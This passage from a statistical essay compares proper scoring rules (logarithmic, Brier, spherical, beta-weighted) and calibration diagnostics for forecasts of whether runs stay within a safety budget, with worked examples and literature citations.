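This error is at least on the cautious side, and a reader who knows the weight can undo it with q = 10p/(1 + 9p). But the correction works only if the assessor minimised the weighted loss. If they ignored the weight and reported their true belief of 0.95, the formula turns their forecast into 0.995 and hides about nine tenths of the risk they reported.

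The same shift appears when the assessor is a trained model. Training adjusts the model to minimise its average loss over past runs, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that only proper rules make the true conditional probability the best answer to that problem. A model that minimises the weighted loss perfectly will therefore output 0.655 for runs that have a 95% chance of keeping the budget.

The score stays proper if we multiply every loss by 10, whether the budget was kept or broken. It also stays proper if we add 10 to the loss for each violation, because the added amount doesn't depend on the forecast. Some other proper rules treat the two outcomes differently, but they change both loss curves together.

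### What an honest forecaster may still get wrong

A proper rule gives assessors a reason to report what they believe, but it does not make their beliefs accurate. An assessor who believes 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95 expects to do best by reporting 0.99, and cannot learn of the mistake from the score until the outcomes arrive. A proper rule also does not guarantee that assessors will look for better evidence. If seeing a layout would raise an assessor's expected score by 0.138 nats and the client pays one dollar per nat, the assessor will not spend 20 cents to inspect it, however much the client would gain. McCarthy's 1956 paper also addressed this problem. He recalled in his letter that the way to make the weatherman run the experiments the client would have run is, in effect, to sell him the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

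Two proper rules can also rank imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose q is 0.95 for every run, and one assessor always says 0.90 while another always says 0.99. Under the logarithmic score, the first has the lower excess loss, 0.017 against 0.041. Under the Brier score, where the excess loss is (p − q)², the second has the lower excess loss, 0.0016 against 0.0025. These are long-run averages, so more data will not remove the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such disagreements as unavoidable and conclude that the scorer must choose a rule to suit the application.

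Luck can also give the worse forecaster the better score. Suppose one assessor correctly says 0.95 and another says 0.99. The overconfident assessor gains 0.041 nats relative to the correct one each time the budget is kept and loses 1.609 each time it is violated. Over 20 independent runs, the overconfident assessor scores better only if there are no violations, which happens 36% of the time. Over 100 runs, the overconfident assessor scores better if there are two violations or fewer, which still happens about 12% of the time.

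With many competitors, luck matters even more. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 yes-or-no questions scored by squared error, with true probabilities spread from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random. In 78% of contests, a contestant who missed by 10 percentage points beat one who missed by 15. Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with misses spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won.

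The best forecasters in this simulation give nearly the same probabilities, so they receive nearly the same score. The weaker ones err in different directions, and a few of them happen to err towards the actual outcomes. For example, if every true probability is 0.5, a perfect forecaster's squared errors over 100 questions always add up to 25. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 400 questions, the average gap grows to 4 but the standard deviation only to 2, which reduces the chance to about 2%.

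Aldous's most striking result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When errors ranged from 15 to 45 percentage points, more accurate contestants won more often than less accurate ones. He also assumed that contestants err independently, but acknowledges that people working from the same incomplete evidence would tend to err in the same direction. It would still be unwise to pick a safety assessor from a large field based on one short contest.

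### Prizes

The proof of propriety assumes that the assessor wants to minimise their expected loss and that the forecast does not change what happens in the run. An assessor who wants a bonus or a prize may have a different aim. Suppose the operator pays a bonus whenever the loss on a run is below 0.02, which requires the assessor to have given the actual outcome a probability above 0.980. An assessor who believes the constraint will be kept with probability 0.95 would never get the bonus by reporting 0.95, but would expect to get it 95% of the time by reporting 0.99. *Who has the best probabilities?* gives the general rule that a reward is usually improper if it is not a linear function of a proper score, so a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score.

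A winner-takes-all prize distorts forecasts in a similar way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that applies directly to budgets. One assessor believes that a run has a 0.8 chance of keeping its budget, and a rival will say 0.9. By the first assessor's own estimate, saying 0.95 instead of 0.8 raises their chance of winning from 20% to 80%, because 0.8 wins only if the run breaks the budget, while 0.95 wins whenever the run keeps it.

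Contestants do this in practice. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to forecast American college basketball on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing in the top five. Contest leaders have the opposite incentive. Niall MacKay recalls in *Who has the best probabilities?* that he was leading a football forecasting tournament with a few games left, and submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated so that he couldn't lose. He recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance, which stops contestants from reacting to the standings, but they can still exaggerate from the start.

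Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that chooses its winner deterministically can make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do just as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two assessors and one run, each assessor's chance is one half plus half the difference between their own score and the other's, where the score is 1 − (p − Y)². The assessor who believes 0.8 then has, by their own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if they say 0.8 and 49.4% if they say 0.95. The lottery needs a score with fixed upper and lower limits, so the logarithmic score would not work without a cap.

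Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, no other contest that keeps two forecasters honest about a single event picks the more accurate one more often, even though the chance here is only 50.5%. For many events, they hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of picking the most accurate forecaster then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. This version keeps forecasters honest only if they do not treat one event's outcome as evidence about another's. A batch of runs that might share a hidden flaw does not meet that condition.

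## Logarithmic score and Brier score compared

An assessor does best by being honest under both the logarithmic score and the Brier score, so propriety gives no reason to choose one over the other. The rules differ in how they rank assessors whose forecasts are wrong, although the rankings are often close. Bickel rescored five years of exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to the four answers to each of 15 questions. The rank correlation between their total logarithmic and quadratic scores was 0.991. The rankings are less likely to agree on forecasts for a well-tested policy, because those forecasts lie close to 1, where the two rules differ most.

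### Errors in percentage points

The Brier score gives a loss of (1 − p)² if the run keeps its budget and p² if the run breaks it, so no forecast can lose more than 1. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and its excess loss is (p − q)².

The other term, q(1 − q), is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows q and reports it. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) proves that even a perfect forecaster should expect a score above zero. The term is 0.25 for a run with a 50% chance of a violation and 0.0099 for a run with a 1% chance. An assessor who carelessly declares every 1% run safe averages 0.01, a much better score than the 0.25 of a perfect assessor of the 50% runs. Brier scores, like logarithmic scores,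 are therefore comparable only between assessors who forecast the same runs.

Under the Brier score, an error of one percentage point costs the same everywhere. Calling a 50% risk 51% has an excess loss of 0.0001, and so does calling a 1% risk 2% or zero. The logarithmic score works differently. For small errors, its excess loss is approximately

(p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)),

which is the Brier excess loss divided by 2q(1 − q). That divisor is 0.5 when the risk of a violation is 50% and about 0.02 when the risk is 1%, so a small error of a given size costs about 25 times as much at the lower risk.

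This can reverse a ranking even when neither assessor makes an extreme forecast. Suppose half the runs in a batch have a 50% risk of a violation and the other half have a 1% risk. One assessor forecasts 47% for the risky runs and the correct 1% for the safe ones. Another forecasts the correct 50% for the risky runs and 2% for the safe ones. On the runs they get wrong, their excess Brier losses are 0.0009 and 0.0001, so the second assessor ranks higher under the Brier score. Their excess logarithmic losses are 0.0018 and 0.0031, so the first ranks higher under the logarithmic score.

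### Two assessors who change places

The disagreement can be much larger when a forecast is close to zero. Suppose the true probability of a violation is 1%, and assessor A says 2% while assessor B says 0.01%. A is 1 percentage point too high and B is 0.99 points too low, so B is slightly closer. But A has overstated the risk by a factor of 2, while B has understated it by a factor of 100. A million runs would produce about 10,000 violations, but A would have predicted 20,000 and B only 100.

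| | A says 2% | B says 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier loss | 0.000100 | 0.000098 |
| Excess logarithmic loss | 0.0031 | 0.0362 |

B has a slightly lower Brier loss, but A's excess logarithmic loss is about twelve times smaller than B's.

Both rules still rank the two forecasts the same way on any single run, as they always do with two outcomes. B scores better if the run keeps its budget, and A scores better if the run breaks it. The rules differ in how many kept budgets offset one violation. Under the Brier score, a violation moves A ahead by 0.0394 and a kept budget moves B ahead by 0.0004, so A scores better in the long run only if more than 1.005% of runs break the budget, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, the amounts are 5.30 and 0.020, and A scores better if more than 0.38% of runs break the budget. The true rate of 1% lies between these thresholds,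 so in the long run the logarithmic score favors A and the Brier score favors B.

Machete (2011) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that if two forecasts miss the true probability by equal amounts in opposite directions, the logarithmic score gives the lower expected loss to the one nearer 50%, unless the true probability is exactly 50%. The Brier score always gives both the same expected loss. For example, if the true probability is 0.95, forecasts of 0.99 and 0.91 both have an excess Brier loss of 0.0016. Their excess logarithmic losses are 0.0413 and 0.0115, so the overconfident forecast's loss is about 3.6 times as large. An overconfident forecast of about 0.976, only 2.6 percentage points too high, would have the same excess logarithmic loss as the forecast of 0.91.

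Machete also proves that a third proper rule, the spherical score, gives a better expected score to the more confident of two forecasts that are equally far from the true probability, whereas the logarithmic score favours the less confident one. The spherical score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability that the constraint will be kept. In the same example, the expected shortfall is 0.00086 for the forecast of 0.99 and 0.00101 for 0.91.

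In expectation, the logarithmic score penalises an error towards 50% less than an equal error away from it. This is useful for safe policies, because an assessor is penalised more for understating a small risk than for overstating it by the same amount. It works against safety when violations are likely, because understating the risk is then penalised less than overstating it. If a policy breaks its budget 95% of the time, an assessor who puts the risk at 91% gets a lower expected logarithmic loss than one who puts it at 99%.

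### A score as a total of wrong decisions

Forecasts matter to an operator because they affect decisions. Suppose a violation does 1 unit of harm and cancelling a run does c units, where c is between 0 and 1. Going ahead has an expected harm of v, the true violation probability, so the operator should cancel if v is greater than c. An operator who relies on a forecast will cancel if the stated violation probability, 1 − p, is greater than c, so c is the operator's action threshold.

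Even a very inaccurate forecast leads to a wrong decision only if c lies between the stated probability and the true one. The average loss from that decision is then |v − c|.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected these decisions with scoring rules. His method of comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases. For a yes-or-no event, a proper score gives each threshold a weight w(c) and adds up the cost of wrong decisions across all thresholds:

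excess loss = ∫ |v − c| w(c) dc, taken over the thresholds between v and 1 − p.

The losses on individual runs have the same form. If a run keeps its budget, every operator with a threshold below 1 − p has cancelled unnecessarily and wasted c. If a run breaks its budget, every operator with a threshold above 1 − p has gone ahead and lost 1 instead of c. So

S(p, 1) = ∫ c w(c) dc, from 0 to 1 − p,

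S(p, 0) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from 1 − p to 1.

With a constant weight of 2, these integrals are (1 − p)² and p², the Brier losses. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the logarithmic losses. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Schervish's representation can be derived from H, the concave curve of expected losses for honest forecasts. The weight at each point equals minus the second derivative of H, so it is larger where the curve bends more sharply.

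The Brier score therefore gives equal weight to all thresholds, so thresholds below 1% receive only 1% of the total weight. The logarithmic score gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 50%, 101 to a threshold of 1% and about 10,000 to a threshold of 0.01%. It gives almost the same total weight to thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% as to those between 0.1% and 1%, although the second range is ten times as wide.

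These weights explain the reversal between A and B. A's forecast of 2% leads operators with thresholds between 1% and 2% to cancel when they should go ahead. Their losses range from 0 to 0.01 and average 0.005. Multiplying this average by the width of the range of thresholds (0.01) and the Brier weight (2) gives 0.000100. B's forecast of 0.01% leads operators with thresholds between 0.01% and 1% to go ahead when they should cancel. Their losses average 0.00495 over a range of width 0.0099, and the same calculation gives 0.000098.

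The logarithmic weights change this balance. A's worst mistakes occur at a threshold of 2%, where the weight is 51, while B's occur at 0.01%, where it is about 10,000. The weighted totals are, as before, 0.0031 for A and 0.0362 for B. About 61% of B's total comes from thresholds below 0.1%, which apply to operators who consider a violation more than 1,000 times as bad as a cancelled run.

Whether A or B is better therefore depends on who uses the forecasts. If a violation is 20 times as bad as cancelling, the threshold is 5% and both forecasts lead the operator to go ahead, which is the right decision. At a threshold of 1.5%, A's forecast leads to an unnecessary cancellation. At 0.5%, B's forecast leads to a run that the operator should have cancelled. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely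 low probabilities. These are people who may have to make decisions at very low thresholds.

A scorer who knows the operator's exact threshold could put all the weight on it and count only the losses from that operator's wrong decisions. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores any error that doesn't move the forecast across the threshold. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) use several formulas to combine probability reports of 0.3 and 0.8. The results range from 0.55 to 0.86, yet four of the formulas lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%. To measure the loss from choosing the wrong formula, they therefore use the logarithmic score as well as decisions with several different losses.

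If the scorer lowers every forecast above 0.999 to 0.999, operators with thresholds below 0.1% do not affect the comparison. The logarithmic weights stay the same between 0.1% and the upper cap.

### Choosing the weights

A scorer can also choose the weights. Any nonnegative weighting gives a proper rule, as long as the resulting losses are well defined, and the rule is strictly proper if the weighting is positive at every threshold between 0 and 1. The scorer can therefore treat violations and false alarms differently without giving assessors a reason to misreport.

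A convenient choice is the beta family, which Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen described in a 2005 working paper. Its weights have the form

w(c) = c^(α − 1) (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting α = β = 1 weights all thresholds equally and gives the Brier score, up to a factor of 2. Setting α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic score. When α is smaller than β, low thresholds get more weight than high ones, which suits operators who consider a violation much worse than a cancelled run.

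For example, α = 1/2 and β = 1 give weights of 1/√c. Writing r for the stated violation probability 1 − p, the losses are

(2/3) r^(3/2) if the run keeps its budget,

4/3 − 2√r + (2/3) r^(3/2) if the run breaks it.

An assessor who wrongly declares a violation impossible loses 4/3, and one who wrongly declares it certain loses 2/3. In the A and B example, the excess loss is 0.00039 for A and 0.00113 for B, which is about 2.9 times as large. A scorer can therefore judge B's forecast to be worse without accepting infinite losses.

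Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives weights of 1/c. The loss is then r if the run keeps its budget and −ln r − p if the run breaks it. Declaring a violation impossible can still lead to an infinite loss, but the loss from declaring one certain is at most 1. For A and B the excess losses are 0.0031 and 0.0362, almost the same as under the logarithmic score. But if a policy breaks its budget 95% of the time, the assessor who says 91% has an excess loss of 0.00087 and no longer has an advantage over the one who says 99%, whose excess loss is 0.00082.

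*Who has the best probabilities?* describes an equivalent rule for forecasting earthquakes. Suppose the correct probability is usually below one in a million. A forecaster who raises the forecast to one in ten loses almost a tenth of their normal payment whenever no earthquake occurs. If one does occur, the logarithmic part of their penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3, instead of at least 13.8. Raising the forecast is worthwhile only if they believe the evidence justifies it.

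Unlike multiplying the logarithmic loss on violations by ten, changing the weights on thresholds keeps the honest report optimal.

Scoring only the runs that broke their budgets, another way to emphasise violations, would give a perfect score to an assessor who declared a violation certain before every run. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can discredit skilful ones, especially if the outcomes are hard to predict. It points to proper weighted scoring rules as an alternative.

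### Ratios or differences

Statisticians who argue over the two rules often have different intuitions about which errors are serious. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens one time in ten. One forecaster always gives it a probability of zero and another always gives it 25%. The zero forecast has the lower excess Brier loss, 0.0100 against 0.0225. Jewson calls it "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens quite often, and he considers 25% a reasonable attempt. He finds the same problem with an event that happens once in 1,000, for which a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of one in 400.

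Jewson concedes that no proof can settle the matter. He argues that people judge small probabilities by ratios, so the difference between zero and 10% is larger than the difference between 10% and 25%. He recommends comparing forecasts by likelihood, which is equivalent to using the logarithmic score, and wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. He limits this advice to users who can't specify their decisions in advance. Users who can, he says, may be able to choose a forecast by the quality of the decisions it leads to.

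The threshold analysis makes his intuition more precise. If the event is a violation, the forecast of zero misleads operators with thresholds below 10%, and the forecast of 25% misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 25%. Someone who finds the forecast of zero worse implicitly gives more weight to low thresholds, which is reasonable for safety forecasts but less so for a user whose thresholds lie around 20%.

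Jewson also claims that the likelihood favours the 25% forecast in every sample, but this is true only once the event has occurred. Until then, the forecast of zero has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. The event has a 35% chance of not happening in ten trials.

The economist Reinhard Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objects that the logarithmic score is hypersensitive to small differences between very small probabilities. Suppose the true probability of a violation is one in a billion. An assessor who says zero has an infinite expected logarithmic loss, while one who says 50% has an excess loss of only 0.693. The logarithmic score therefore ranks the second assessor higher, even though a forecast of 50% would lead operators to cancel unnecessarily at about half of the possible thresholds. The forecast of zero would mislead only operators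 who consider a violation more than a billion times as bad as cancelling.

Both extreme examples are persuasive, and a capped logarithmic score ranks the forecasts sensibly in both. With a cap of 0.999, the assessor who says zero in Selten's case has an excess loss of about 0.001 and scores much better than the one who says 50%. In Jewson's case, the forecast of 25% scores better, with an excess loss of 0.07 compared with 0.37 for the forecast of zero. The scorer still has to choose the cap, which requires deciding the lowest threshold anyone might act on.

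Selten's other argument applies fully to budget forecasts because it does not depend on extreme forecasts. He requires the excess loss to stay the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped, so that the penalty for believing the wrong one of two theories does not depend on which is true. He calls this condition neutrality. Bickel reports that Selten proved the quadratic rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality, and that Savage had proved in 1971 that it is the only rule with a symmetric loss for two outcomes.

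The logarithmic score fails the condition because its excess loss changes when the true and reported risks are swapped. Reporting a 1% risk as 0.01% gives an excess loss of 0.0362, while reporting a 0.01% risk as 1% gives 0.0095. The Brier score gives 0.000098 in both cases.

But neutrality is hard to justify for safety forecasts. In both cases, the misled operators are those with thresholds between 0.01% and 1%. In the first case they go ahead with runs they should cancel, and the worst mistakes are at the lowest thresholds, while in the second they cancel runs they should start, and the worst are at the highest thresholds. The totals match for every pair of probabilities only if all thresholds have equal weight, so any reason to give low thresholds more weight is also a reason to reject neutrality.

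Friedman gave another argument for the Brier score, proposing that a rule should reward forecasts for being close to the truth according to some measure of distance. Bickel notes that Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical rules meet this requirement and conjectured that the logarithmic rule does not, whatever the distance measure. Nau replied in 1985 that the requirement only adds a hard-to-justify consistency condition on comparisons between probability distributions.

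### Arguments that need a third outcome

Several well-known arguments have little or no bearing on a forecast with only two outcomes. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the logarithmic score from three requirements: additivity, locality and strict propriety. Locality excludes no scoring rule when there are only two outcomes. Additivity matters only if the scorer wants to treat a group of runs as a single forecast. Suppose an assessor gives each of two independent runs a 90% chance of keeping its budget, and both keep it. Their separate Brier losses add up to 0.02. If the scorer treats the pair as one event with four possible results, the corresponding quadratic loss is 0.0262. The logarithmic loss is 0.211 either way.

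Philosophers also debate how to measure the accuracy of a person's degrees of belief. In 1998 James Joyce argued that people should obey the laws of probability because, if their beliefs break those laws, some other set of beliefs is more accurate whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already given a similar argument using a quadratic score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, identify conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace the quadratic score.

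For example, suppose an assessor gives a 97% chance that a run will keep its budget and, separately, a 5% chance that it will break it, which add up to 102%. If the scorer grades both statements, changing them to 96% and 4% improves both the total Brier score and the total logarithmic score, whether or not the run breaks its budget. The argument therefore doesn't favour either rule. It also doesn't apply if the assessor states only p, because the scorer then calculates the violation probability as 1 − p.

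In *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), Richard Pettigrew argues for the Brier score in particular. One of his premises is a symmetry condition like Selten's. This premise applies when there are two outcomes, but it faces the same objection if the score is meant to support safety decisions.

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis (2016), in *The Brier Rule Is Not a Good Measure of Epistemic Utility*, argue the opposite by showing that the Brier score can get worse when someone correctly eliminates a false possibility. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance that a run will stay within budget, 45% that it will go slightly over and 45% that it will go far over. The assessor then learns that it can't go far over, and revises the first two probabilities to 18% and 82%. If the run stays within budget, the revision has raised the sum of the squared errors from 1.215 to 1.339, even though it gave the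 true outcome a higher probability. The logarithmic loss has fallen from 2.303 to 1.705. With only two outcomes, eliminating the false one can't worsen the Brier score, because it leaves certainty in the true one.

A similar difficulty affects a method of revising beliefs that Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived from the Brier score in 2010. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance of staying within budget, 9% of going slightly over and 1% of going far over. New evidence reduces the combined chance of an overrun from 10% to 4%, but gives no information about its likely size. Minimising the expected Brier loss spreads the six-point reduction as evenly as possible between the two kinds of overrun, leaving 4% for a slight overrun and zero for a severe one. The assessor therefore rules out the worst outcome without any evidence about it. Minimising the expected logarithmic loss keeps the ratio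 at nine to one and gives 3.6% and 0.4%. Again, the problem does not arise with two outcomes, because the evidence then fixes both probabilities.

These examples matter if a safety forecast separates minor violations from severe ones, but they are no reason to prefer the logarithmic score for a forecast that a run will stay within its budget.

Bickel's other argument does apply with two outcomes. An assessor whose pay depends on the score may want to avoid large losses as well as earn a good average, and will then shade their forecasts towards 50%. Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which someone who believes 90% would do best to report about 64% under a quadratic score. That calculation assumed a particular attitude to risk, and Bickel finds that the distortion is minor in many situations. He also finds that the logarithmic score is usually the least affected of the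 three rules if the assessor has an exponential utility function, a standard model of risk aversion. Machete objects that an assessor's utility function need not be exponential, so this advantage depends on the assessor's attitude to risk.

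## Calibration curves and what they leave out

An average score can rank assessors, but it doesn't show whether an assessor with a poor score was too optimistic or too cautious. To find out, an engineer can group runs with similar forecasts and calculate the fraction of each group that stayed within budget. A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots these fractions against the forecasts.

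### Building and reading the curve

The engineer divides the forecasts into bins, such as 0.6–0.7 and 0.7–0.8. For each bin they calculate the mean forecast and the fraction of runs that kept the budget. They then plot a point with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated assessor's points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. These are the bins for an invented assessor who forecast 1,000 runs:

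| Forecasts | Runs | Mean forecast | Runs that kept the budget | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 67 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 156 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign and weighting each bin by its share of the runs:

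ECE = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.063.

A point below the diagonal means that the assessor was overconfident about safety, because fewer runs kept the budget than the forecasts implied. Here, every bin except the lowest is below the diagonal. The top bin probably matters most to an operator. The assessor put the risk of a violation at 3% for those runs, and 10% of them broke the budget. Some engineers plot the probability of a violation instead, which puts an overconfident assessor's points above the diagonal, so it helps to check the axis labels first.

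Some of the gaps may be due to chance. The standard error of an observed frequency f from n runs is √(f(1 − f)/n), which is 0.047 in the lowest bin and 0.013 in the top one, so the gap of −0.02 could easily be noise, but the gap of 0.07 could not. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends plotting each point at the bin's mean forecast rather than its midpoint. The top bin's midpoint is 0.95, and plotting the point there would shrink the visible gap from 0.07 to 0.05.

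A cruder check compares the mean forecast with the overall frequency. Here these are 0.872 and 0.813, a difference of 0.059, which is slightly less than the ECE because the lowest bin's error has the opposite sign and partly cancels the others.

### Two perfectly calibrated assessors

Suppose that half of all runs keep the budget with probability 0.98 and the other half with probability 0.70. One assessor can't tell the two kinds apart and says 0.84 every time, which matches the 84% of runs that keep the budget in the long run. Another assessor can tell them apart and says 0.98 for the first kind and 0.70 for the second. Both assessors are perfectly calibrated, with a long-run ECE of zero.

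The assessor who always says 0.84 has an expected Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344 and an expected logarithmic score of 0.440. The better-informed assessor has expected scores of 0.1148 and 0.354.

The difference matters to an operator deciding whether to cancel a run. If a violation does 1 unit of harm and cancelling a run does 0.1, the operator should cancel when the risk of a violation is above 10%. A constant forecast of 0.84 implies a risk of 16%, so the operator cancels every run, and the average harm is 0.1 per run. With the informed forecasts, the operator cancels only the risky runs, and the average harm falls to 0.06.

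### Splitting a score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these two qualities in a Brier score. The same derivation works for any proper score. Suppose an assessor uses a limited set of forecast values. Let w_k be the share of runs that received the forecast p_k, f_k the fraction of those runs that stayed within the budget, and f the fraction of all runs that did.

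The average loss on the runs that received p_k is

f_k S(p_k, 1) + (1 − f_k) S(p_k, 0),

which is L(p_k; f_k) in the notation used earlier. It equals H(f_k), the loss from forecasting f_k itself, plus an excess loss that we can call D(p_k; f_k). Averaging over all the forecast values gives

average score = Σ w_k D(p_k; f_k) + Σ w_k H(f_k).

Now consider someone who forecasts the base rate f for every run. Their average loss is H(f), and splitting it over the same groups of runs gives

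H(f) = Σ w_k D(f; f_k) + Σ w_k H(f_k).

Using this to replace Σ w_k H(f_k) in the assessor's score, we get

average score = Σ w_k D(p_k; f_k) − Σ w_k D(f; f_k) + H(f).

The sum containing p_k is the miscalibration, which is zero if every forecast matches the observed frequency. The subtracted sum is the resolution, which is large if the assessor's forecasts separate runs with very different chances of keeping the budget. The last term, H(f), is the uncertainty from the base rate and is the same for everyone who forecasts these runs.

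For the Brier score, D(p; q) is (p − q)² and H(f) is f(1 − f), which gives Murphy's formula. For the logarithmic score, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) states the general version and cites a 2009 paper by Bröcker for the proof.

In the example the base rate is 0.84, so the uncertainty is 0.1344 for the Brier score and 0.4397 for the logarithmic score. The table adds a third assessor, who can tell the two kinds of run apart but is too optimistic about both. This assessor gives a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.98, and 0.80 when it is 0.70.

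| Forecasts | ECE | Brier miscalibration | Brier resolution | Brier score | Log miscalibration | Log resolution | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1344 | 0 | 0 | 0.4397 |
| 0.98 or 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.1148 | 0 | 0.0852 | 0.3545 |
| 0.99 or 0.80 | 0.055 | 0.0051 | 0.0196 | 0.1199 | 0.0160 | 0.0852 | 0.3705 |

The optimistic assessor has a better Brier score than the one who always says 0.84, but is worse calibrated. This contradicts the common claim that a lower Brier score means better calibration, which *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* lists as a misconception. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), for example, still describes a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, although it also notes that the score mixes calibration with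 accuracy. That description holds only at the two extremes, where every forecast is 0 or 1 and all of them are right or all are wrong. A perfectly calibrated assessor can score 0.1344.

### Choosing the bins

Most assessors use many different forecast values, so the shape of the curve depends on how the engineer groups the forecasts. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots curves for day-ahead rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, in summer 2016. Grouping one method's forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins gave very different curves.

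The ECE is just as sensitive to the choice of bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assessor gives 1,000 runs slightly different forecasts, all close to 0.9. With all the runs in one bin, chance alone produces an expected ECE of about 0.008. Ten bins of 100 runs give about 0.024, and 100 bins of ten runs give about 0.070. The ECE rises because smaller bins have noisier frequencies, and the noise doesn't cancel across bins because the ECE ignores the sign of each gap. Using too few bins can hide real errors, because errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin.

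In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of one image classifier trained on different subsets of the data. When they changed the number of bins used to measure calibration error from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between a version's measured calibration error and the quality of its predictions reversed.

Dimitriadis and his co-authors assume only that the true chance of an event never falls as the forecast rises, so they don't have to choose bins. Their method, isotonic regression, sorts the runs by forecast and starts with each run in its own bin. It merges any bin that has a higher observed frequency than the next one up, until the frequencies never decrease. Suppose six runs, in order of increasing forecast, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the algorithm merges those two runs,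 and the fitted frequencies become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. In simulations, this method estimated the true curve more accurately than the binning methods they compared it with, at every sample size.

Calibration plots can also show uncertainty bands. To make a consistency band, a program simulates all the outcomes many times as if every stated forecast were correct, and plots the range in which the curve usually falls. A curve that leaves this band is evidence of miscalibration. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true curve might lie. Both bands assume that the runs are independent or at least exchangeable, so a hidden flaw shared by many runs would make them too narrow.

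The isotonic curve also splits any proper score exactly. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if the fitted frequencies replaced the original forecasts. Resolution, which the paper calls discrimination, is how much those frequencies improve on a constant forecast of the base rate. Neither can be negative. Murphy's formula is exact only if each bin contains a single forecast value.

The rain forecasts show why the split is useful. A constant forecast of the overall rain frequency had a Brier score of 0.244. The European weather centre's ensemble forecast, based on 52 simulations, did worse, at 0.266, and a statistically adjusted version of it scored 0.232. The original ensemble had higher resolution than the adjusted version, 0.044 against 0.030, but scored worse because its miscalibration was also higher, 0.066 against 0.018. Replacing both sets of forecasts with the fitted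 frequencies would give scores of 0.200 for the original and 0.214 for the adjusted version. These corrected scores are somewhat optimistic because the correction was fitted to the same few dozen days.

### Forecasts close to certainty

Safe policies receive forecasts near 1, where a calibration curve is hardest to read. On a standard plot, a forecast of 0.999 with an observed frequency of 0.997 appears to lie on the diagonal, although the assessor has understated the risk by a factor of three. Even with unlimited data, this mistake adds at most 0.002 to the ECE, which, like the Brier score, measures errors in percentage points.

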